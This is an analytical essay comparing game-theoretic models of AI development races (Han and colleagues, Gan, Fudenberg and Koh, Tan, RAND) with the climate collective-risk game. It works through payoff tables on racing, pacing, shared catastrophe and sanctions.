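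Han and colleagues also point out that their model treats the pursuit of a distant goal as a single race. Building artificial general intelligence, for example, would probably require solving several problems on different timescales. A company might then spend decades in a series of short contests, each with a large prize of its own. In each contest, it would have the incentives of a short race, even though the final goal was far off.

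## What carries over to AI developers, and what does not?

*Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives*, by the researchers who built the race model, compares that model with the climate game. It describes climate models as involving people who don't want to pay a personal cost for a collective target, and who are all at risk if the group falls short. It describes an AI race as a contest in which the winner gains a large advantage and the risk falls more on individual developers or users. The two games also differ in how they end and in what players give up by being cautious.

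| | Climate game | Race model |
|---|---|---|
| What players work towards | A total that the whole group needs | A prize for whoever arrives first |
| Who loses when things go wrong | Everyone in the group | The developer that took the risk |
| When the game ends | After a fixed number of rounds | When a developer reaches supremacy, possibly at random |
| What caution costs | Money | Money and speed |
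| Whether a careless player can make up for it later | Yes, by paying more | No |

Players in both the climate game and the short race described above have reason to fear being the only careful one, but they have far more reason in the race. At a 60 percent risk, a climate player who contributes her 20 euros in a group of free-riders halves her expected payoff from 16 euros to 8, and the others gain nothing. In the race, a developer that switches to safe development alone loses 94 percent of its payoff and doubles its rival's.

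The climate game has no prize for the winner, yet such a prize may be the stronger of two reasons AI companies race. The other is that each company bears only part of the danger it adds. In Gan's model, the prize accounts for 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if full-speed development has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, and for 44 percent if that chance is 25 percent. These figures are averages, because the prize's share depends on which of the two reasons he removes first. They also depend on how fast he assumes companies race, since he sets the strength of the competition to match that speed.

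In the basic race model, developers cannot free-ride on each other's safety, because each developer's precautions reduce only its own risk of disaster. A careless rival can hurt a careful developer only by beating it to the prize. A player in the climate game may gain by contributing extra to rescue the group, but a developer in this model has no reason to contribute to anyone else's safety. Free-riding and the incentive to protect others both return in models where one developer's disaster ruins the others.

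Delay also has different effects in the two models. Players in the climate game can contribute nothing for five rounds and still reach the target, because only the final total counts. In the race model, a developer that skips safety work for the first half of the race faces half the full risk, however careful it is afterwards.

Some safety work, such as research on how to control AI systems, can help every developer and builds up over time, like money in the common account. Other safety work, such as testing a product before its release, mostly protects that product's users. A developer that skips those tests can't undo any resulting harm by testing its next product more thoroughly.

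### Why time matters in each game

In the climate game, extra rounds give players more chances to coordinate and sometimes let them wait longer, but they don't change the value of success. Whenever the risk is above one half, players do better if they all contribute, whether the game has ten rounds or a hundred.

In the race model, a longer race spreads the prize over more rounds, so the length of the race changes the payoffs. This is why Han and colleagues find that developers can be too careless in a short race and too careful in a long one.

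The climate game alone therefore doesn't predict the reversal, in which compliance could become harmful. Someone who knew only that game might expect a longer race to need fewer rules, because developers would have time to build trust, or more rules, because they would put off their safety work.

The climate game can produce a reversal, but only if the cost of contributing changes. Suppose each player still started with 40 euros but had to pay 2 euros every round, however long the game lasted. At a 90 percent risk, players who contribute throughout a ten-round game keep 20 euros each, compared with an expected 4 if nobody pays. After 18 rounds they would keep only 4, and in any longer game they would do better to contribute nothing. This would be true even if they trusted each other completely, because the cost recurs every round while the amount at stake stays the same.

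### A deadline that players can move

Neither game models the worry that racing leaves everyone less time to make AI safe. In its Charter, as quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), OpenAI warns of "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In the climate game, nobody can bring the deadline forward. In the race model, a fast developer ends the race sooner, but this doesn't make its rivals' work more dangerous.

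In an invented example, six labs together need to do 120 units of safety work, and each can do at most 4 units per round. They start with ten rounds before the deadline, and each lab that speeds up brings the deadline one round closer for all six.

| Labs that speed up | Rounds available | Work per lab per round, if all six contribute | Work per lab per round, if fast labs do no safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
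| 0 | 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 7 | 2.9 | impossible |
| 5 | 5 | 4.0 | impossible |
| 6 | 4 | impossible | impossible |

If every lab keeps doing safety work, the group can still reach the target despite quite a lot of racing. With five rounds left, though, no lab can miss a single unit, and with fewer than five, the target is out of reach. If the labs that speed up also drop their safety work, three of them are enough to make success impossible.

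Waiting also becomes much more dangerous. The most successful players in Abou Chakra and Traulsen's simulations contributed nothing for the first half of the game. If the six labs did the same and one then sped up, they could do at most 96 units of safety work in the four rounds left. The lab that speeds up removes up to 24 units of possible work, only 4 of which are its own.

Gan's model has a moving deadline of this kind, because safety knowledge builds up month by month. Three racing companies get through the dangerous period in 18 months. A common rule on how much computing power they devote to research would stretch the period to 69 months and reduce the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to about 4 percent. The 75 percent is an assumption, so the model is more useful for showing how much time could matter than for predicting the risk.

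*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) proves a limit similar to the one in the invented example. If safety work is too unproductive, developers can't both meet a deadline and keep the risk below a given ceiling. In this model, as in Gan's, S units of safety knowledge multiply the danger at a given level of capability by e^(−S), so cutting the danger to a tenth takes about 2.3 units. At the rate in Gan's baseline, 0.086 units a month, that takes about 27 months, longer than his racing companies have.

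All of this assumes that safety takes calendar time. Fudenberg and Koh go further and assume that safety advances at a fixed pace whatever the firms do. If more capable AI systems also sped up safety research, shortening the race would reduce safety by less than these models suggest. If safety only required testing each product properly, as in the race model, a developer could be perfectly safe however little time it had.

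### Unequal players

So far, the players have mostly been identical. In *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) had 240 students in Germany play the climate game at a 50 percent risk, with the computer choosing everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In equal groups, each player paid 2 euros a round. In unequal groups, three players paid 4 euros a round and the other three paid nothing, leaving the "poor" with 28 euros and the "rich" with 40. Every group then had 36 euros in its account and seven rounds to raise the other 84. In half of the groups, players could also announce twice how much they planned to give, but these announcements were not binding.

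| Groups that reached the target | No pledges | Pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Unequal | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

With ten groups in each version, the fall from five successes to two could easily be chance. The unequal groups' behavior is more informative. If everyone paid 2 euros a round from then on, a poor player would end with 14 euros, the same as her expected earnings if nobody paid, while a rich player would end with 26 instead of an expected 20. The poor therefore had little reason to contribute unless the rich paid more. In the groups that succeeded, the rich made up for the unequal start, and everyone paid about 20 euros in total. In the groups that failed, the rich paid about 13 euros and the poor about 18, including the 12 that the computer had paid for them.

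In groups that later succeeded, rich players paid an average of 3.17 euros in the first free round, compared with 2.06 in groups that failed. Tavoni and colleagues conclude that early leadership by the rich is decisive. But their experiment didn't assign some rich players to pay early, so the successful groups may have been more cooperative from the start.

The same advice would be risky for a leading AI developer. A rich player in the climate game who pays early loses some money, but the others can't use her payment to overtake her. A leading developer that slows down for safety gives its rivals a chance to catch up. It can slow down first without being overtaken only if its lead is large enough or its rivals have their own reasons to slow down too.

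Han and colleagues worked with Cimpeanu on a network version of the race model, in which developers are unequal in another way because some of them, the hubs, have many more rivals than others. In short races, these uneven networks led to safe development at many levels of risk where unsafe development would otherwise have taken over. Arranging developers on a grid, with four rivals each, made almost no difference.

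Hubs help because other developers copy them. With the payoffs from the short race at a 60 percent risk, a hub with 20 rivals that all copy it earns 51 per race (1,020 in total) if it is safe, and 30.6 per race (612 in total) if it is unsafe. A safe hub therefore becomes more successful as more rivals copy it, while an unsafe hub becomes less successful. When the researchers divided each developer's earnings by its number of rivals, uneven networks behaved much like even ones. Their result depends on hubs earning more, and so attracting more imitators, because they take part in more races.

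A network in which a few hubs have many more competitors than the rest may describe companies that sell AI products in many separate markets. It is a poor description of the few companies at the frontier of AI. Those companies all compete with one another, so none of them is a hub, and their network lacks the unevenness that helps in the simulations.

### Is an AI race a prisoner's dilemma?

Analysts disagree about whether an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. Some think it is closer to a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to show restraint if the other does too. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, as does the climate game at high risk.

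In a short race where unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, the race model is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of a setback is between 33 and 67 percent, and a stag hunt when the risk is higher. Below 33 percent, both developers prefer that neither is careful. They have the same preference in a single round if the risk is ignored, so the dilemma arises only because the risk builds up over the race.

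In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also find that the answer depends on the risk. In their model, two countries choose between a baseline and an accelerated path to AGI, and exactly one gets there first. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but if either accelerates, both suffer a loss that represents the danger of rushed AGI.

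Suppose arriving first is worth 100, arriving second is worth 20, and a country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance of arriving first. The table shows one country's expected payoff at two levels of the shared cost.

| Expected payoff | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country accelerates | 60 | 60 |
| It accelerates alone | 66 | 46 |
| Only its rival accelerates | 34 | 14 |
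| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |

At a shared cost of 10, accelerating is always better, so both countries accelerate and end up with 50 instead of 60. At a cost of 30, a country with a restrained rival does better to hold back. The threshold is a cost of 16, because accelerating alone raises the chance of winning by 20 percentage points and winning is worth 80 more than losing, for an expected gain of 16.

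The size of the winner's advantage therefore matters as much as the danger. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the usual case for racing is structured as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that supporters of racing may overestimate what the winner gains and that racing makes rivals more likely to race. If arriving second were worth 60 instead of 20, the example would switch to a stag hunt at a shared cost of 8, so the column with a cost of 10 would become a stag hunt too.

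In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) replies that Abraham and colleagues describe the situation before a race has begun. Once a rival is accelerating, a country bears the shared cost whatever it does. In the table, it then gains 16 by accelerating too, whether the shared cost is 10 or 30. Tan calls this the cancellation effect and concludes that a larger catastrophe doesn't deter countries that are already racing.

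The two views can be reconciled, because mutual acceleration is also stable in a stag hunt. Tan's argument explains why one country wouldn't stop accelerating on its own, but it doesn't rule out both countries stopping together. The argument also depends on the danger being as great when one country races as when both do. If a country's own restraint made catastrophe less likely, the danger would no longer cancel out when that country compared racing with restraint.

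*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops that assumption. In its model, two countries are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds people at almost all economically relevant work. Each can race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if the country wins, which is the paper's estimate from surveys of AI researchers. Pausing slows a country down but removes that risk. A country that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of building superintelligence first and preventing a catastrophe.

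The next table applies their formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything and a small lead matters a lot. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 0, so a catastrophe cost of 2 means that a catastrophe is worth −2.

| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | A mutual pause is stable above a catastrophe cost of | A mutual pause is the only stable outcome above |
|---|---|---|
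| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 88% | 3.6 | 3.6 |

When the countries are equal, a mutual pause can hold even if catastrophe is only moderately worse than losing, but a mutual race is also stable until the harm from catastrophe reaches 8.9. A mutual pause is harder to sustain when one country clearly leads. In the last row, the weaker country can raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader pauses. If the harm from catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and the weaker country races. Rich climate players who acted first tended to bring the others along, but here the leader's restraint gives the weaker country a reason to race.

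The pause in this model is also less demanding than a real moratorium, because when both countries pause, one of them still builds superintelligence safely. Suppose instead that nobody built it under a moratorium, that each country valued this outcome halfway between winning and losing, and that a country that broke the agreement was sure to win. Equal countries could then sustain a moratorium if the harm from catastrophe exceeded about 2.3, which is higher than the 1.6 needed for the model's pause, but not drastically so.

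A forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches nearly the same condition with simpler assumptions. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. A side that builds it alone either wins or loses control of it, and losing control ruins everyone. Restraint is stable if the chance of losing control is above 1/(1 + k), where catastrophe is k times as bad as winning is good. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the chance must be above 10 percent. One commenter objects that leaders may value winning much more than that, for instance because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age. If winning were as good as catastrophe is bad, the chance would have to be above 50 percent.

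Stability is still a weak guide to what countries would do. In the forum post's game, a country that thinks its rival is equally likely to build or to hold back should hold back only if the chance of losing control is above 2/(2 + k). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, that threshold is 18 percent instead of 10. In the RAND example, a country this unsure of its rival should hold back only if the shared cost is above 32, so it should accelerate even when the cost is 30. Proof that the rival is complying could change that decision without changing either side's payoffs, which is why both the forum post and Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so heavily.

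Abraham and colleagues also study a longer version of their game, in which AGI may arrive in any round and the countries earn something from ordinary progress until it does. With the values above and a shared cost of 10, restraint is stable only if a country with a careful rival earns more per round by being careful than by accelerating. The difference has to be at least 6 if AGI has an even chance of arriving in each round, but only about 0.7 if the chance is 10 percent, so restraint is easier to sustain when AGI is distant.

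Han and colleagues assume the opposite about ordinary products. In their long-race example, a safe developer with a safe rival earns 1 per round, while one that turns unsafe earns 2.16 before any setback. With those earnings in the RAND example, restraint would never be stable at a shared cost of 10. At a cost of 30, it would be stable only if AGI was less than about 13 rounds away on average. The 13-round figure depends on invented payoffs, but whenever careless work earns more along the way, a longer wait for AGI gives countries more to gain by abandoning restraint.

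## What happens when one developer's disaster ruins everyone?

In the basic race model, an unsafe developer risks only its own earnings. Many people worry that a disaster with advanced AI would reach far beyond the company that caused it, which would make the race more like the climate game. The threat of a shared disaster might make developers more careful, because each has more to fear, or less careful, because their own precautions no longer protect them from a rival's mistakes. Different models support each possibility.

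### Sharing the loss in the race model

Han and colleagues tested a version of their race model in which a safe developer loses a fraction γ of its payoff when an unsafe rival has a disaster. If γ is 0, the risk is private, as in the basic model. If γ is 1, both developers lose everything.

In a short race, this changes almost nothing. A safe developer with an unsafe rival has already lost the prize, so the rival's disaster can only reduce its income from product sales. In the earlier example with a 60 percent risk, a γ of 1 lowers that income from 1.8 per round to about 0.7. Both figures are far below the 51 that two safe developers earn, and the dilemma zone still runs from 0.33 to 0.78.

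In a long race, unsafe conduct can spread at more levels of risk when one developer's disaster ruins everyone. A safe developer then earns less whenever its rival is unsafe, but the unsafe developer loses no more than it would if the loss weren't shared.

Both results depend on Han and colleagues' questionable assumption that the payoff of two unsafe developers doesn't change, so each still keeps its earnings with probability 1 − p_r. That makes sense if a disaster is no more likely with two unsafe developers than with one. But if each can cause its own disaster, and either disaster ruins both, they keep their earnings only if neither causes one. If the two risks are independent and each is 60 percent, the chance of that is 16 percent instead of 40.

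Two safe developers in a short race then do better than two unsafe ones when

p_r > 1 − 1/√s,

and safe development spreads when

p_r > 2 − √(1 + 1/s).

For s = 1.5, the dilemma zone would run from about 0.18 to 0.71, so it becomes wider and moves towards lower risks. These boundaries are calculated from the rules of the race; Han and colleagues do not report them. At a risk of 30 percent, for example, two unsafe developers earn about 54 per round each when the risk is private, so a safety rule would reduce their earnings slightly. If a disaster at either developer ruins both, they earn only about 37 each, and a rule would raise that to 51.

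Shared ruin gives developers more reason to want a safety rule, but a developer with a safe rival is just as tempted to break it as before. The rival adds no danger, so the developer still gains by turning unsafe whenever the risk is below 0.67.

The next table applies the same test to the long-race example, in which customers catch unsafe conduct in 10 percent of rounds.

| Who loses in a disaster | All-safe pays better above | Always-safe conduct spreads above | Conditional safety spreads above |
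|---|---|---|---|
| Only the unsafe developer (γ = 0) | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.25 |
| A safe rival loses half (γ = 0.5) | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.33 |
| A safe rival loses everything (γ = 1) | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Either developer's disaster ruins both | 0.29 | 0.55 | 0.29 |

The first three rows use Han and colleagues' formulas. The rise from 0.25 to 0.49 in the last column is weak evidence about shared risk. A γ of 1 happens to lower a conditionally safe developer's payoff by exactly as much as the setback risk missing from the original formula would.

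In the last row, each unsafe developer adds its own danger, which makes the argument for encouraging risk much weaker. At the 40 percent risk used earlier, two unsafe developers would earn 0.71 per round instead of 1.19, less than the 1 they would earn by being safe. Below 29 percent, they would still earn more by being unsafe, but they would tend to become unsafe without encouragement.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

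In Fudenberg and Koh's model, any disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Each firm chooses a speed at every moment, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed), and its capability is its total progress so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and the preparedness of institutions, rises at a constant speed g that is slower than full speed. A disaster can strike at any time, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold. The danger may grow as that firm gets further above it, and it continues during a pause because the dangerous systems already exist.

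There is no final prize. At full speed, a firm's progress makes its own profits grow at rate α and its rival's shrink at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when they advance together.

Suppose α is 30 percent a year, β is 20 percent, and firms discount future profits at 15 percent a year. The threshold rises at half of full speed, and above it disaster strikes at a constant rate of λ per year. Two firms start exactly on the threshold. If both race, their profits grow by 10 percent a year until disaster strikes. If both pace, meaning they advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow by 5 percent a year without risk.

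Joint pacing is then worth 1/(0.15 − 0.05), or 10 years of current profits, to each firm. Joint racing is worth 1/(0.15 − 0.10 + λ). At a hazard of 10 percent a year, that is only 6.7 years of profits. At 2 percent it is 14.3. In general, both firms earn more by pacing when

λ > (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the growth each firm gives up when all of them slow down together. In the example it is 5 percent a year, so firms do better by pacing once the hazard is above 5 percent.

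This comparison shows what the firms would prefer, but not what they will do. To study that, Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. The pacing strategy depends on where the firm stands:

- A firm that is behind races to catch up.
- A firm that is ahead may race for a while, but then pauses until the threshold or its rival catches up.
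- Firms that are level race up to the threshold and then advance with it. If they are slightly above it, they pause, but if they are far above it, they race.

Pacing can last only if the firms earn more from it than from joint racing. Otherwise a firm that starts level with its rival on the threshold will break away, since by racing forever it earns at least the joint-racing payoff, whatever the rival does. When pacing earns more, breaking away leaves a firm worse off because the rival sees it and races too. Pacing therefore becomes stable at the same hazard at which it becomes more profitable than joint racing, which is 5 percent in the example.

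Racing stops being stable only at a higher hazard, (1 − g)α, which is 15 percent in the example. If a firm is level with a rival that always races, slowing down doesn't reduce the danger, which depends on the more capable firm. A firm that is ahead of such a rival can stay at the threshold, which keeps both firms safe until the rival catches up. But it gives up 15 percentage points of growth a year by waiting, since the rival's progress hurts its profits either way, so it will wait only if the hazard is above 15 percent.

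| Hazard above the threshold, per year | Value of joint pacing, in years of current profits | Value of joint racing | What is stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 14.3 | Racing |
| 6% | 10 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
| 10% | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 20% | 10 | 4.0 | Pacing |

Between 5 and 15 percent, the firms face a coordination problem much like the one in the climate game at high risk. Both would rather pace together, but neither will pace if it expects the other to race. The gap between the two cutoffs is (1 − g)β, so it grows with the damage that each firm's progress does to its rival and disappears if there is no damage.

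When the danger grows with distance from the threshold, Fudenberg and Koh replace λ with an effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make joint racing worth the same. They find that a higher hazard and faster safety progress both favour pacing. In the example, a threshold that rises at 80 percent of full speed instead of 50 percent lowers the two cutoffs to 2 and 6 percent, because firms that keep to it give up less growth. More patient firms are more willing to pace if the danger grows with distance, since they care more about the high risks later in a race.

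### Starting late and hiding progress

Firms that have already raced far past the threshold may not stop. At a hazard of 10 percent in the same example, two equally advanced firms would pause if the threshold could catch up with them within about 3.2 years. If it would take longer, they would keep racing, because they would lose years of growth by pausing and still be exposed to the danger. A climate group can also fall so far behind its target that further contributions are pointless, but that happens because of the deadline, whereas for the firms it is too late because of how much dangerous capability they have already built.

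Hidden progress can undermine pacing, to a degree that depends on the hazard. In another version of the model, a fixed delay passes before a new system earns money, creates danger or becomes visible to the rival, so a firm can race unseen during the delay and keep the lead it builds.

In the example, pacing can hold despite a delay of up to about one year when the hazard is 6 percent, and almost six years when it is 10 percent. Above 15 percent, it can hold despite any delay. A firm considering a secret race has to weigh its lead against the danger it would create for itself, so a greater danger can deter it from racing for a larger lead. But joint racing is still possible at every hazard in this version, so transparency about unreleased systems makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it.

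Cooperation between the firms doesn't always make them as safe as possible, either. Fudenberg and Koh show that if firms can make their behaviour depend on the whole history of the race, both can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing. This is possible for some firms in the middle range of hazards, including those in the example at a hazard of 10 percent. The firms count only their own lost profits as the cost of a disaster, so they may agree to more danger than the public would want.

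### Can shared ruin fail to deter anyone?

Tan reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In his model, two players can each deploy artificial general intelligence at a cost of I. With probability π, the system works safely and is worth V. Otherwise, it causes a catastrophe and each player loses D. If the winner takes everything, a player that deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, while a player that lets its rival go first can expect −(1 − π)D.

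The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels out, so going first is better whenever V exceeds I/π, however large D is. But deploying has a positive expected payoff only when V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Tan calls the range between these two values the "suicide region", because each player in it would rather deploy first than let its rival do so, even though it expects to lose by deploying.

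Suppose deployment costs 10, the system is 80 percent likely to be safe, and a catastrophe costs each player 100. The suicide region then covers any system worth between 12.5 and 37.5. If the system is worth 20, a player that goes first expects to lose 14, while one that goes second expects to lose 20. Raising the cost of catastrophe to 1,000 leaves the lower end of the region at 12.5 and moves the upper end to 262.5. A worse catastrophe therefore doesn't deter anyone from deploying, and it makes deployment harmful over a wider range of system values.

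The probability of catastrophe still matters, because an unsafe system also brings its owner no prize. If the system were only 40 percent likely to be safe, the lower end would rise from 12.5 to 25. The risk of getting no prize is a weak deterrent when deployment costs little compared with the prize.

Beliefs about who is safer can make matters worse. If a player thinks its own system is 80 percent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 percent, it will think that going first lowers the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. With a catastrophe cost of 100, that reduction is worth 10, enough to cover the whole cost of deployment, so the player would deploy even an otherwise worthless system. Tan calls this extra motive the "saviour premium". It grows with the cost of catastrophe, and two rivals can both have it, although they can't both be right about who is safer. A player that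 thought its rival was safer would have a reason to let the rival go first.

These comparisons leave out the possibility that neither player deploys yet. In the example with a system worth 20, two players that both hold off lose nothing, which is better than losing 14. A player that trusted its rival to wait would therefore wait too, which would give safety researchers time to make the system safer. Tan accepts something close to this when he discusses monitoring, since he expects a leader to go back to weighing the risk of catastrophe if it can verify that its rival is still far from being able to deploy. His fears are most convincing near the end of a race, when either side could deploy at any moment and neither could respond in time.

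### Does one developer's restraint lower the risk?

The two models differ most in what happens when one side holds back. In Tan's, the rival deploys anyway, and the chance of catastrophe stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's, a leader that slows down makes both firms safer for a while, and a rival that follows the pacing strategy will join it at the threshold. Their model includes Tan's problem as the special case in which two firms are level and one always races. The other's restraint then achieves nothing, so racing can remain stable even when both would prefer to pace.

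The short race shows how much depends on whether one developer's disaster ruins everyone. Suppose each developer has another business that earns 60 per round, which a disaster would destroy. The risk is 60 percent, the rival is unsafe, and the small income from AI products is ignored. The table shows the expected earnings of the developer facing that rival.

| Expected payoff per round, against an unsafe rival | If two unsafe developers are no more dangerous than one | If each adds its own risk |
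|---|---|---|
| Stay safe | 24 | 24 |
| Become unsafe too | 54 | 21.6 |

In the middle column, the developer gains 30 by being unsafe too, and the cancellation effect makes this gain the same whether its other business is worth 6 or 6,000 per round. In the last column, a second unsafe developer cuts the chance of avoiding a disaster from 40 to 16 percent, so the developer does slightly better by staying safe. This holds whenever its other business earns more than 50 per round. It would also prefer to be safe if its rival were safe, because it would earn 110 per round instead of 84, and the dilemma would be gone.

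This example also shows why sharing the loss made so little difference in the short races of Han and colleagues. A developer in their model has no other business, so once it has lost the prize, it has almost nothing left to lose in a disaster. Players in the climate game have money at stake until they have contributed all of it. A real AI company that falls behind still has a business to lose, and its owners and employees could lose their lives, so a catastrophe should worry them more than the race model implies.

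In Gan's model of three racing companies, if one almost stops its capability research, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three almost stopped, it would fall to about 6 percent. One company acting alone can therefore achieve about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would. That is more than Tan's model allows for, but the company would give up most of its chance of winning.

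### Why companies race faster than they would together

Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the danger before a company would accept it. He does this to separate the effect of the prize from the effect of each company bearing only part of the danger it adds. He measures danger as the total hazard over the whole period, and a 1 percent reduction means lowering this total by 0.01, which lowers the chance of catastrophe by at most one percentage point.

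When three companies follow a common rule, they all delay together, so none gains on the others. The only cost in the model is that their profits arrive later and lose 0.25 percent of their value per month. The companies should accept another month of delay if it lowers the hazard by at least that much.

A company that delays alone slows only its own research, which produces a third of the hazard, so it gets a third of the reduction that a joint delay would bring. Even without a prize, a month's delay would be worthwhile for it only if the same delay by everyone would lower the total hazard by at least 0.75 percent. Gan calls this the hazard externality. Delaying alone also lowers the company's odds of winning the prize, so it loses another 2.5 percent of its expected value. Its total loss is then 2.75 percent a month, and a joint delay would have to lower the hazard by three times that,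 or about 8.3 percent, for delaying alone to be worthwhile.

| Situation | Reduction needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 8.3% | 50% | 75% |
| They count all the hazard they add, but still compete for the prize | 2.75% | 3.1% | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but they count only their share of the hazard | 0.75% | 0.33% | 12% |
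| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the prize for speed lowers the chance of catastrophe by 63 percentage points, 91 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve. But if companies already counted all the hazard they added, removing the prize would lower the chance only from 33 to 6 percent, or 39 percent of that reduction. The earlier figure of 65 percent is the average of the 91 and 39 percent shares. Removing the prize first has a larger effect because the two motives multiply each other. A company that gets only a third of the benefit of its caution gives three times as much weight to every private reason to hurry, including the prize.

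The prize matters less when the danger is smaller. If racing at full speed carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, removing the prize first achieves 69 percent of the gain from removing both the prize and the hazard externality, while removing it second achieves 20 percent. Averaged over the two orders, the hazard externality is the larger cause.

The prize plays a large role partly because Gan sets the strength of the competition to match an assumed racing speed. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, no strength of competition can explain such a fast race. The surveys of AI researchers he cites give medians of only 5 to 10 percent, although he argues that the chance should be higher in a race as fast as the one he models.

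Delay also helps only if safety research makes progress in the meantime. If research made no progress, going slower would only prolong the time spent with dangerous systems, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the companies down.

Given that safety research progresses, even a modest delay can help. Gan finds that the best common rule delaying the finish by at most 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent. Without that limit, a common rule would lower it to about 6 percent, or about 4 percent if the rule also required every company to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety.

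Companies also race faster when the dangerous period is shorter, even with the same competition for the prize. If the same total danger falls within fewer months, each month with a dangerous system becomes riskier, and getting through the period quickly has its own safety benefit. At the racing pace, this benefit offsets 2.6 percent of hazard per month when the period lasts 18 months, and 6.4 percent when it lasts nine. The race model of Han and colleagues also predicts more carelessness when supremacy is near, but there the reason is that the prize outweighs everything else.

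Gan finds that, in an idealised case where every company immediately published its findings about capabilities, companies would slow down without any rule to the pace they would choose under a common one. Both motives for racing would disappear. No company could get ahead, so speed would no longer help it win the prize. Each company's research would also speed up everyone else's, so the company would bear the full danger it added. In practice, a company could still get a head start by publishing late or keeping some of its research private. Immediate publication also goes much further than the transparency that Fudenberg and Koh recommend, which would let rivals see how far a company had got without giving them the means to catch up.

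### More companies, more ways to fail

When disasters are private, adding developers makes safety harder to sustain but doesn't change when safety is better for the group. If one disaster ruins everyone, the number of developers affects both how hard safety is to sustain and when it is better for the group. The next table assumes a short race with s = 1.5 in which each unsafe developer has an independent chance p_r of causing a disaster that leaves everyone with nothing.

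| Developers | All-safe pays better above | Same boundary with private risk | Safe development spreads above | Same boundary with private risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

If five developers each have a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them will. If a disaster harms only the developer who causes it, all five would earn more by being unsafe, and a safety rule would only slow them down. If one disaster ruins all five, they would earn more by all being safe, but each would still be tempted to take the risk. The innovation zone, where Han and colleagues warn against regulation, almost disappears when there are many developers and any one of them can ruin the rest.

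In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, having too many firms leads to something like Tan's suicide region. Fudenberg and Koh point out that these firms make a single decision about speed and safety. They can't watch a rival and respond, so they can't use anything like the pacing strategy. A few companies that can observe each other may therefore race less readily than the model predicts.

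The effect of an extra company also depends on whether it brings new resources. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues split a fixed pool of resources among more companies, but in Gan's model each new company adds its own computing power. The chance of catastrophe in Gan's model rises from 53 percent with two companies to 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. The whole increase comes from companies choosing to go faster, because in the baseline the industry's danger at a given pace is the same for any number of companies.

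## Which rules work in a short race, and which in a long one?

So far, we have assumed that a safety rule makes every developer comply. In practice, somebody has to enforce it, usually at a cost and without knowing how dangerous the technology is. The race model has been used to study sanctions, rewards and voluntary agreements, all in short races.

### Slowing down a careless rival

Exposing unsafe conduct barely deters it in a short race, so *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* looks at sanctions that reduce speed. The paper adds a developer that always works safely and slows its rival after any round in which the rival was unsafe. The rival then loses s_β steps per round, and the sanctioning developer loses s_α because sanctioning takes effort. The sanctioning developer might report the rival to the authorities or the press, or refuse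 to work with it.

The table applies this to the short race used earlier, with supremacy 100 steps away and an unsafe speed of 1.5. It ignores market income. The last column gives the setback risk above which sanctioning developers spread and unsafe ones decline.

| Steps lost per round (sanctioner, rival) | Speeds afterwards | Who wins the prize | Sanctioning spreads above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 1 and 1.5 | Unsafe developer, after 67 rounds | 0.78 |
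| 1 and 1 | 0 and 0.5 | Unsafe developer, after 198 rounds | 0.60 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | Both stop | Nobody | 0.33 |
| 0.3 and 1 | 0.7 and 0.5 | Safe developer, after 142 rounds | Any risk |

When both sides lose the same number of steps, and the unsafe developer can still move, the boundary is approximately

p_r > 1 − 1/(3s − 2s_α).

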